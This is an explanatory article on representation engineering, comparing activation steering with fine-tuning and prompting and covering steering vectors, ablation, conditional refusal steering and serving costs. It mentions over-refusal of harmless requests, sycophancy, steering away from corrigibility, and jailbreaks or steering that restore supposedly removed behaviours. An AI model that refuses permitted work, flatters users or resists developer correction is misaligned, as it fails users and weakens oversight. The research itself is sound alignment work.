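# Representation engineering as an alignment method: what it can and cannot remove compared with fine-tuning and prompting

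## What is representation engineering, and what would it mean to remove a behaviour?

Representation engineering is a family of techniques for changing a language model's behaviour through its internal activations, the numbers it computes between taking in a text and producing the next word. Practitioners find how the model encodes a concept, such as honesty or hostility, and then use that knowledge to detect the concept or to strengthen or weaken it. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 130 papers on the subject, most of them less than a year old at the time. The field is also called activation engineering or activation steering, but Wehner and colleagues prefer the broader term "representation engineering" because some of the methods write the change into the model's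 weights.

The older ways to change a model are to prompt it differently or to train it further. Whether any of these methods removes an unwanted behaviour or only hides it depends on what "remove" means.

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar processing layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers. Each layer takes that list, mixes in information from earlier tokens, processes the result further and adds its output back to the list. The list at a given layer is the token's activation there. The running total that each layer reads from and adds to is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the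 model converts the final list into next-token probabilities.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, has 32 layers and activations 4,096 numbers long (Raj, 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*), so a single token produces 131,072 numbers in the residual stream alone. Activations change with every input, while the weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training, stay fixed until someone retrains or edits the model.

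### Three places to intervene

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for adapting a trained model by whether they modify the input, the weights or the activations.

Prompting changes the model's input. A developer writes an instruction ("be polite to customers") or supplies a few worked examples, and the model conditions on them like any other text. This needs no training, but results vary with the prompt's wording and even with the order of the examples.

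Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example replies and adjust the weights to make those replies more likely. Preference training uses comparisons between replies instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between replies, developers train a second model to predict those choices, and they then optimise the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without the second model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for any of these methods by freezing the original weights and training small matrices that add a correction to them.

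Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The most common version multiplies a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, by a chosen strength and adds the result to the residual stream at a chosen layer. When the vector is no longer added, the model behaves as it did before.

### Concepts as directions

Adding the same numbers to every activation should make text politer only if models encode politeness in a regular way. The linear representation hypothesis describes one such way. If an activation's 4,096 numbers are the coordinates of a point, then under this hypothesis a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and the point's distance along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. One can therefore read the concept by measuring that distance and change the concept by moving the point along the direction. *The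 Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) identifies a second assumption in the theory, that concepts which do not logically interfere can also be changed independently. If this assumption is false, a push towards politeness may change other concepts too.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year around a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version has much better support, as *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) also concludes. But Lee and colleagues complain that the weak version is close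 to unfalsifiable, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is one of the features that aren't directions.

They propose tying every claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, and one of their examples shows why. Researchers trained a small model on game records of the board game Othello, then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from activations, to recover the state of the board. Linear probes that classified pieces as black or white were only 62–75% accurate, while those that classified them as "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99%. The board was linearly readable, but only when the pieces were labelled relative to the player.

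Steering in practice rests on a more modest claim than either version. Ostermann and colleagues assume only approximate linear structure that is stable and widespread enough for pushing along a direction to have predictable effects, whether or not linearity holds for every concept or layer. This is a reasonable working assumption, but it can fail for any new concept or model, so a successful steering vector for sentiment is weak evidence that steering will work for a concept like deception.

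Finding a direction that reads a concept also doesn't guarantee a direction that changes it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe and a steering vector are different mathematical objects, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. A steering vector is a displacement, while a probe is a set of weights for taking a measurement. If we rescale the activation space so that its first coordinate doubles, the steering vector's first entry must double too, but the probe's first weight must halve to give the same reading. The two become interchangeable only after we choose how to measure lengths and angles.

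### Where the field came from

The idea is older than large language models. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) describes arithmetic on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Queen". Others soon tried to remove gender bias from word vectors by similar subtraction. The arithmetic was less reliable than the "Queen" example suggests. Lee and colleagues cite one set of word vectors that solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

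Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, applied the subtraction to the activations of a running model. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the resulting vector while the model processes a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love vector added, the continuation was a declaration of devotion. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to over 90%.

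Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named the field and divided it into reading, which locates a concept in the activations, and control, which alters it. They warned that what works for reading may not work for control. In their grading of evidence, predicting a concept from activations shows a correlation, while stimulating or suppressing the activity and watching behaviour change shows a causal effect. Deleting the activity and measuring what the model can no longer do tests whether it was necessary, and restoring it after deletion tests whether it was sufficient. Some of their control methods train LoRA matrices to reproduce the shifted activations and then merge them into the weights, so the line between steering and fine-tuning is not sharp.

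### Suppression, linear erasure and removal

Suppose a customer-service chatbot insults people in 50 of every 1,000 replies. Its developers apply a fix and announce that the insults are gone, which could mean any of three things.

They may mean that they have *suppressed* the insults. For example, subtracting a steering vector at every step might reduce the rate to 1 in 1,000, but the rate rises again when the vector is removed. An instruction to be polite or a filter on the output can also suppress insults; *SoK* (2025) notes that suppression can act on the input, the hidden state or the output scores. Supporting this claim requires a large sample of replies to new prompts, with the fix on and off. Steering also requires a control, because any large enough disturbance changes what a model writes. Raj compared 109 steering settings with random vectors of equal length. The real vectors moved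 the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, and the random ones moved it by about 0.001.

*Linear erasure* means editing the model's activations so that no linear probe can tell whether a conversation contains an insult. To show that they have achieved this, the developers must train new probes after the edit and find that these do no better than guessing on unseen conversations. The failure of the old probe is weak evidence, since the information may survive along another direction. Even if every new linear probe fails, a non-linear classifier might still succeed, and the chatbot might still insult people. Lee and colleagues distinguish a feature that can be decoded from one that the model uses to produce its output, and establishing the second requires an intervention. The chatbot's insults may depend on something the probes never measured. A chatbot that never insults anyone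 may also carry an easily decoded concept of an insult, which it needs in order to recognise when a customer is being abusive.

*Removal* is the strongest claim. It means that the chatbot can no longer produce the behaviour, even on new inputs or after modest further training. The evidence for it comes from trying to bring the insults back and failing; a low insult rate is not enough. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) collect cases from machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget something, in which supposedly forgotten material returned. In some cases, a paraphrase, another language or a jailbreak (a prompt built to get round a model's safeguards) was enough to bring it back. Others took a little more fine-tuning, an edit to the activations, or quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) tested restoration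 systematically. They located the internal features for a supposedly forgotten class of images, steered them back up and checked whether the model recognised the class again. Recognition returned to a high degree for most of the 12 unlearning methods they tested. Because these were image classifiers, the figure does not carry over to chatbots, though the same reasoning applies to testing them.

Almost any capable model will learn to insult people from enough examples, so a test that trains the repaired chatbot further should compare it with a similar model that never insulted people. If the repaired chatbot starts insulting people again after 20 examples and the comparison model needs 2,000, the repair left in place part of what produced the insults.

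Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for a different, stricter standard, under which the model must be indistinguishable from one retrained without a specified set of data. That standard suits a request to delete somebody's records but fits the chatbot badly, because nobody can list the training examples that taught it to insult. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, add that removing data does not guarantee that a model will stop producing similar content. A model that never saw a picture of Spiderman may still draw something very like him, and a model that never read an insult could presumably assemble one from ordinary words. Removing a behaviour therefore has to mean that the model loses the ability to produce it, whether or not any training data was removed.

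Under this definition, steering at run time cannot by itself remove a behaviour, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the vector. Yoon and colleagues make the same point about guardrails and prompt-side methods, which they class as external filters. A customer who can reach the chatbot only through the company's website may never notice the difference, as long as the vector stays on and no input elicits the behaviour despite it.

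### Why two tests of the same edit can disagree

Many steering studies don't evaluate written replies. Instead, they give the model a question with two or more lettered answers and measure how far steering shifts the probability from one letter to another. This takes little compute and needs no judge to score replies. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) acknowledges that free text is what ultimately matters, but relies mainly on multiple choice because earlier work found that results in the two settings generally correlate. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) also reports broad agreement between them, but chiefly about which method of building a vector works best, which is weaker than agreement about whether a given vector works. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) had already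 argued that multiple-choice scoring fails to capture steering in open-ended text.

More recent experiments support the objection. Raj used vectors that had passed multiple-choice tests to steer free-text answers, which an AI judge scored from 0 to 4. Scores for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, moved in the intended directions, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 when steered down, but steering up also lowered it, to 2.51.

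In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in two Llama 2 chat models. Steering strongly increased refusal on multiple choice but not in free text, and it increased sycophancy in free text but not on multiple choice. The two studies used different models and steering strengths, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but neither gives much reason to trust a multiple-choice score alone.

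Part of the explanation is that a vector can push a model towards an answer's letter rather than its meaning. Gao and colleagues built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". With this lettering, the average push towards the target answer was 4.63 on their log-likelihood scale, but that score could not distinguish an effect of the letters from an effect of the meaning. They then applied the same vectors with A meaning "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". The push towards the old letters was still 3.00, while the push towards the intended meaning was −0.33, slightly the wrong way. Vectors built on another dataset, of judgements about everyday actions, did follow the meaning, so not all vectors have this problem.

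A multiple-choice score also depends on a single token, but *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) observes that in real use, steering has to hold across a whole response. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so a small push can fade or build up, and sometimes the text breaks down. Raj had to discard 12 of 288 sets of free-text answers because at least one answer in each never ended, a problem that a multiple-choice test can't detect. If the insulting chatbot's score for the rude option fell, the vector might be reducing rudeness or only making the letter A less likely, so the developers would have to read the replies to find out.

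## How is a concept's direction found and changed?

To steer the insulting chatbot, its developers need a vector that represents insults, a place in the model to apply it and a rule for changing the activations. In most methods, they first collect contrasting examples, record the model's activations on them and compute a direction from those activations. They then choose a layer, token positions and a steering strength, and edit the activations while the model runs.

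### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from questions with two lettered answers. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with A for yes and B for no. They attach the letter that shows the target behaviour to one copy of the question and the opposite letter to another, run the model on both copies and record the activation at the letter. Because the copies differ in a single token, most of what the activations encode about the question cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ are the two activations for question i, the steering vector is the average difference over all N questions:

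v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

This is called the difference of means. Turner and colleagues had used a single pair of prompts, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise from any one pair. The effect of the answer letters cancels out only if each letter stands for the behaviour about equally often, so Wehner and colleagues advise randomising the order of the answers. The vectors in which A always meant "taboo" were computed without this randomisation.

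The next step is to choose a layer. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the recorded activations always separated by answer letter, but by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal, this separation appeared suddenly at layer 10. Panickssery and colleagues then added and subtracted the vector at each layer in turn and measured the effect on 50 unseen questions. The effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model.

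Finally, they multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it at every token after the user's prompt. When a user proposed eating only dessert, the 7B model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector at strength 2 and advised against it at strength −2. Larger strengths degraded the writing, so they kept to a narrow range. The method worked better for some behaviours than for others. In the 13B model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes from developers) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. But adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

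### Other ways to compute a direction

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* proves that, of all fixed vectors v, the difference of means minimises the average squared distance between the shifted negative activation, h⁻ + v, and its positive partner, h⁺. This result is about activations, so it doesn't guarantee that the same vector changes the model's replies more than any other.

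**Principal component of paired differences.** Zou and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. If dᵢ = h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ is the difference for pair i and d̄ is the average difference, then v is the unit vector (a vector of length 1) that maximises

Σᵢ (v · (dᵢ − d̄))²

The dot in v · d means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Principal component analysis can miss the concept because the direction in which the pairs' differences vary most may not be the direction they share. If every pair differed by the same vector, the difference of means would recover it, but the principal component would be undefined because the differences would not vary. The principal component's sign is also arbitrary, so developers must check which direction along it means "more insulting".

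**Probe weights.** A linear probe estimates the probability that an activation came from a positive example as p = σ(w · h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where yᵢ is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The steering vector is w divided by its own length. In the same comparison on Llama 2 7B Chat, steering towards corrigible answers gave them an average probability of 86% with the difference of means, 79% with probe weights and 64% with the principal component. Wehner and colleagues found the difference of means ahead in six of the seven studies that compared such methods.

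A direction that detects a concept well can still steer a model poorly. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Probes and differences of means detected the concepts about equally well, scoring 0.940 and 0.942 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the same directions were used for steering, the probes scored 0.098 out of 2 and the differences of means scored 0.239. Yao and colleagues described this gap between detection and steering in theory.

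**Sparse-autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. It learns them from a large collection of activations, with no labels for any concept. An encoder computes the feature strengths f and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets weak features to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty for using many features. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the activation, and can serve as a steering vector.

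The developers must then find which of thousands of features represents insults, and Wehner and colleagues warn that there may not be one. Choosing a feature by how accurately it detects the concept doesn't solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues did this, the average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

**Vectors trained by gradient descent.** It is also possible to skip the recordings and train the vector on the model's output. The developers supply prompts x with desired replies y, freeze the weights, and adjust v in small steps to maximise

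Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎; h ← h + v)

A vector v can be trained to increase the log-probability of each token of a desired reply, given the prompt and the preceding tokens, while the model runs with v added. This is the same objective as in supervised fine-tuning, but training changes only v. Preference-based versions also make undesired replies less likely. In tests by Wu and colleagues, trained vectors ranged from nearly as good as LoRA to almost useless, depending on the details of training.

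### Changing the activation

Addition computes h′ = h + αv, where α is the steering strength. The size of the change depends on both α and the length of v. *AxBench* scales most of its vectors to length 1 and then sets the strength relative to how strongly the concept appears in sample text, while *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves each vector at whatever length the averaging produced. The same α may therefore make a much larger change in one study than in another.

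Addition applies the same push however much of the concept is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation, because the strength setting alone does not determine how the model behaves after steering. Directional ablation instead measures the component along v and subtracts exactly that amount. For a v of length 1:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Suppose an activation has three numbers instead of thousands, and the insult direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. On one token the activation is h = (4, 3, 2), so its component along v is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 4.8. Subtracting 3v gives (2.2, 0.6, 2), whose component along v is 1.8, so some of the insult signal remains. Ablation subtracts 4.8v and gives (1.12, −0.84, 2), whose component along v is 0.

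On another token the activation is h = (1, 0.5, 2), whose component along v is 1. Subtracting 3v now overshoots zero and makes the component −2, which may be outside its usual range on ordinary text. Ablation again makes it 0. Both edits leave the third number of h unchanged because the third number of v is 0.

Zero is not always the neutral value, however. Polite replies might have an average component of 1 along v, in which case ablation would push them below normal. The affine variant moves the component to a reference value r instead:

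h′ = h − (h · v)v + rv

The reference r is usually the average component on examples without the behaviour. With r = 1, the first activation becomes (1.72, −0.04, 2), and the second does not change because its component is already 1.

| Edit | Component along v for h = (4, 3, 2) | Component along v for h = (1, 0.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 1 |
| Subtract 3v | 1.8 | −2 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 |
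| Affine, r = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some methods also rescale the edited activation to its original length. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) does this to avoid disturbing later layers. However, rescaling can weaken the edit and alter unrelated values. Adding 3v to (4, 3, 2) raises the component along v from 4.8 to 7.8, but rescaling brings it back to about 5.1 and shrinks the unrelated third number from 2 to about 1.3.

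After v is ablated at one layer, later layers can still write along it again. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) therefore ablates v at the input of every layer and at the outputs of the components inside each layer. Developers can also build the edit into the weights by replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − vvᵀW, which cannot write along v. Both versions remove only one direction, whereas the LEACE method computes an edit that provably prevents any linear probe from detecting the concept in the data used to fit the edit.

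Researchers usually choose the layer and strength by search. Siu and colleagues try every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth, with whole-number strengths from −3 to 3 for methods that add a vector. They discard any setting that shifts next-token probabilities too far on ordinary instructions, then keep the pair that works best on validation examples. The filter measures only the prediction made at the last token, so it would not catch a reply that breaks down halfway.

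### Steering only when a test fires

A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests will usually make it refuse harmless ones too. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a small Qwen model, which declined to name two countries that use the euro when the refusal vector was always on. The model answered under the paper's conditional method, though it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

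Their method, CAST, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector. The condition vector c represents a type of prompt, such as requests for hate speech, and comes from activations averaged over whole prompts of that type and of a contrasting type. The edit is

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · αv

where proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The function f is a switch that equals 1 if the similarity passes a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. For some layers the test runs the other way and fires below the threshold. A search over labelled prompts selects the layer, the threshold and the direction of the test.

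The similarity simplifies to |h · c| / (‖h‖‖c‖), the share of h's length that lies along c. Take c = (0, 0, 1) and a threshold of 0.5. The activation (4, 3, 2) scores 0.37 and is not edited, while (1, 0.5, 2) scores 0.87 and is, although both have a component of 2 along c. The score is the same whether h points along c or directly against it. In practice, Lee, Padhi and colleagues apply another non-linear function to the projection, which they found made the test more predictable.

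Once a prompt meets the condition, CAST adds the behaviour vector at every later step. Developers can join several conditions with "or", for example to refuse prompts that involve either adult content or social stereotypes. They can also reverse the rule, so that a legal assistant refuses everything except legal questions. But steering now also depends on a classifier, so if the condition vector misses a harmful prompt, the model processes it without steering.

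The test can also set the direction of the push. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) uses a condition vector to estimate whether a logical argument is valid, then chooses the sign of α accordingly. One version of the method raised a small Llama model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. *GAPS* (2026) switches steering on or off separately for each number in the activation at each generated token, partly by checking whether that number looks more typical of the unwanted concept than of the desired one.

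### Editing the prompt or each generated token

Editing the activations at the prompt's last token directly changes the first word of the reply, because the model predicts that word from that position. The edit affects later words only indirectly, through attention (the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens) and through the words the model has already written. A reply that opens with "Sorry" will probably continue as a refusal without further edits.

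Editing the model's activations at every generated token keeps the effect from fading, but it also disturbs the model where the concept is irrelevant, such as in the middle of a calculation. Wehner and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that steering at every token controls behaviour more strongly than a single early edit but does more harm to the quality of the text.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, measured this trade-off on four models and five tasks. They compared steering throughout the reply with editing activations only at the last prompt token, or at five tokens starting there. The short edits often kept much of the control and preserved more of the models' accuracy on knowledge and mathematics questions, though steering throughout gave stronger control in some cases. In two tasks, the aim was to control the format of the final answer after a stretch of reasoning,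 and the early edit still influenced it long after steering had stopped. The experiments do not show whether the effect persisted through the altered activations or through the words already written.

An early edit resembles a prompt because both act through the initial context. Zhu and Zhu prove an exact equivalence for a single attention component at one layer. If all other activations are held fixed and the weights meet certain conditions, some edit to one existing token has the same effect as appending a token to the prompt. The proof doesn't extend to a whole model generating text freely.

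Prompts also differ from constant steering in how their influence varies along a reply. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took replies that a model had written under an instruction to be sycophantic and ran the model over the same words with and without the instruction. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave the push that the instruction had exerted at each token. It was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas ordinary addition pushes equally everywhere. They then trained a small function to predict the right strength for each token from its activation, using

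h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

This steered better than existing methods that use a constant strength, especially when they counted only coherent replies.

### How an edit reaches the output

A steering vector is added at one layer and passes through every later layer before it affects the model's output. Each of those layers contains attention heads and a further processing block, the MLP. For each token, an attention head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a key from each token up to that point. These comparisons, which researchers call the query-key circuit, determine how much weight each token receives. The head then uses those weights to average another set of lists, the values, and writes the result to the residual stream through an output matrix. The output-value circuit, as this part is called, determines what information the head passes on.

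Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested which of these routes carries a steering vector's effect. They studied refusal in three small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using vectors that made the models either more or less likely to refuse. Steering alone produced the intended response on 80–100% of test prompts. At each step of the reply, they also ran the unsteered model on the same text, saved its attention weights and forced the steered model to use them. The success rate fell by only 8.83 percentage points on average. When they forced the steered model to use the unsteered model's values instead, it fell by 64 points. Steering refusal therefore depended far more on what information the attention heads passed on than on which tokens it came from.

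The vector acted through the MLP blocks as well as through attention. Removing its direct contribution to the MLP blocks led to a loss of about 45 points, almost as much as the 47 points lost by removing its direct contribution to the attention values. Cheng and colleagues did not investigate the MLPs in detail.

They also traced the effect through individual connections between components. When they kept the steered signal on about 10% of the connections above the steering layer (900 of 8,790 in Gemma) and reset the rest to their unsteered state, they recovered 85% of the effect on next-token predictions. They repeated the analysis in the Gemma and Llama models with two vectors trained by gradient descent. These pointed in quite different directions from the difference of means (cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42), but the important connections overlapped by roughly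 90% or more. The connections found for one vector also worked for the others, while a random set twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

The output-value route also made some vectors easier to interpret. A head transforms the steering vector in the same way for every input, apart from a scaling factor, so Cheng and colleagues could compute the result and look up the words it favoured. One Gemma head turned the vector into one that favoured words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", even when the raw vector corresponded to nothing recognisable.

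All of this concerns one behaviour, at one layer per model, with the vector added to the residual stream. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies vectors added directly to the queries instead. Adding αr to a query changes token j's attention score by α(r · kⱼ)/√d, where kⱼ is the token's key and d is the number of dimensions in the key. This is the edit's only immediate effect, so this kind of steering can work only by changing how much the heads attend to each token.

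This shift in attention also causes damage. In ordinary text of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention, and steering often drew attention away from them towards less informative ones. Blocking nearly all such shifts protected the model's reasoning but largely eliminated the steering effect. Luo and colleagues had more success blocking only the shifts from important tokens to unimportant ones, which kept over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the loss on other tasks by a factor of five to seven.

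## What does fine-tuning for each task cost, and what does steering save?

Steering is appealing partly because it can adapt a model without training a new one. Suppose the company with the insulting chatbot has 1,000 clients, and each wants a version with its own tone and its own list of topics to avoid. The company must pay for data, training, storage, computing time to serve customers, and tests of every version. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, is usually the most expensive. But LoRA and prompting are also much cheaper than full fine-tuning, so steering has to be compared with them too.

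### Storage

A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB. Full fine-tuning produces another file of that size for every client.

Suppose the model has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. LoRA corrects a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 × r and r × 4,096, where r is the rank. At rank 8, the thin matrices together hold 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers. Adapting two weight matrices in every layer takes 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 numbers, or about 8 MB. A steering vector for one layer has 4,096 numbers, or about 8 KB.

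| Method | Numbers per version | One version | 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7 billion | 14 GB | 14 TB |
| LoRA, rank 8, two matrices per layer | 4.2 million | 8 MB | 8 GB |
| Steering vector, one layer | 4,096 | 8 KB | 8 MB |
| 100-token system prompt | (text only) | under 1 KB | under 1 MB |

Replacing full copies with LoRA saves nearly 14 TB, and replacing LoRA with steering saves another 8 GB. The second saving can be larger because many developers use bigger adapters (the sets of matrices that LoRA adds). *Scute* (2026), which describes software for serving adapters, lists one rank-64 adapter at 0.34 GB.

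A prompt takes almost no disk space but needs more memory while the model runs. The model stores the attention keys and values for every earlier token in its key-value cache. If each of 32 layers stores 4,096 numbers for the key and 4,096 for the value, at 2 bytes per number, one token takes about 0.5 MB. A 100-token prompt takes about 52 MB, more than the rank-8 adapter. Many newer models need less because they share keys and values between heads.

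### Examples and training

Full fine-tuning needs far more memory than running the model, because the GPU must also store several numbers used to update each weight. *LoRAFusion* (2025) calculates that an n × k weight matrix takes 16nk bytes with full fine-tuning, compared with 2nk + 32r(n + k) bytes with LoRA of rank r. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 8, that is 268 MB with full fine-tuning and 36 MB with LoRA. At 16 bytes per weight, fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 GB, too much for a single 80 GB GPU.

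LoRA usually performs almost as well as full fine-tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) trained models on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. Full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA in all 72 comparisons of prediction error on held-out examples, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. LoRA does not always use less compute, though. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), it used fewer GPU-hours than full fine-tuning on two of three types of model, but on one of those two it reached only about half of full fine-tuning's accuracy. It used more GPU-hours on the third type because its best training schedule there was longer.

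A difference-of-means vector requires contrasting examples but no training. Ostermann and colleagues estimate from earlier work that 80–100 pairs are enough for a stable vector, while LoRA needs about as much data as full fine-tuning. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that its method takes about 15 minutes of preparation and no more GPU memory than running the model. A rank-8 LoRA run on Llama 3 8B in *Nonlinearity as Rank* (2026) took 11.6 hours and used 31.7 GB of memory, but it trained the model to write better code, which is a bigger change than most steering vectors are meant to make.

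LoRA can be cheap. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for detecting unsafe prompts, and the whole study took 109 hours on rented GPUs and cost $88.60. Repeated attempts can use much more compute than the final training run. In *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026), a single run took two to six hours, but the original experiments, including the search for good settings, took roughly 2,500 GPU-hours.

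### Serving many versions at once

A company that serves only one LoRA version can add the adapter to the model's weights in advance, so the model runs no slower than before (*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026). With 1,000 versions, the company would keep one base model in memory and apply the matching adapter to each request. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes this as standard practice at cloud providers, whose servers typically hold thousands of adapters.

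A server slows down when the requests in a batch use many different adapters. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran batches of 256 simultaneous requests through Mistral 7B. When the number of different adapters in the batch rose from 8 to 128, the time to generate each token rose from 35.72 to 80.04 milliseconds. Part of the slowdown occurred because the software set aside enough GPU work for the full batch for every adapter, however few requests used it. Li and colleagues reduced this waste and switched some adapters off partway through replies, which let the server handle up to 3.02 times as many requests but lowered accuracy by an average of 1.82 percentage points.

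Adding a steering vector should cost almost nothing. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calculates that it increases the arithmetic in Llama 2 7B by 0.000032%. Measured slowdowns are often much larger:

- *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found no measurable slowdown in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that handled one request at a time.
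- *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) measured about 15 milliseconds per token with steering and 10 without, and the gap widened in larger batches.
- Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, steered all 28 layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This cut the number of tokens per second by 6.5–12.3% in batches and by 21% for single short requests. Two older steering tools were 10.8 and 22.3 times slower than theirs in batches with long replies.

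Since the addition itself is trivial, most of the extra time presumably comes from the software that interrupts the model to make it.

Steering software can also let each request specify its own vector, layers and strength, as *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes, so one copy of the model could serve all 1,000 clients. *Scute* gives some idea of what such small files could save at this scale. With 1,024 customers on one GPU, the GPU handled six requests per second within a set time limit using adapters made of only a few vectors, compared with four using LoRA versions of the same adapters. However, these adapters were trained, and the gain depended on specially written serving code.

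### Is a vector cheaper than a prompt?

Zhengxuan Wu, the first author of *AxBench*, argues in the blog post *On representation steering* (2025) that researchers should measure the efficiency of steering rather than assume it. The post compares steering with prompting, which takes up a smaller share of memory and computation as conversations grow. A 100-token prompt takes up about 2.4% of the key-value cache in a 4,096-token conversation and 0.6% in one four times as long. The model must also attend to the prompt whenever it generates a token. For a 400-token prompt, Wu estimates that this adds 1.56% to the computation in a 512-token conversation and 0.24% in a 4,096-token one. A steering vector adds far less, but the possible saving is small, and a company using one has to store it and build it into its software. Wu accepts that steering may be worth this effort where users try to override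 the prompt.

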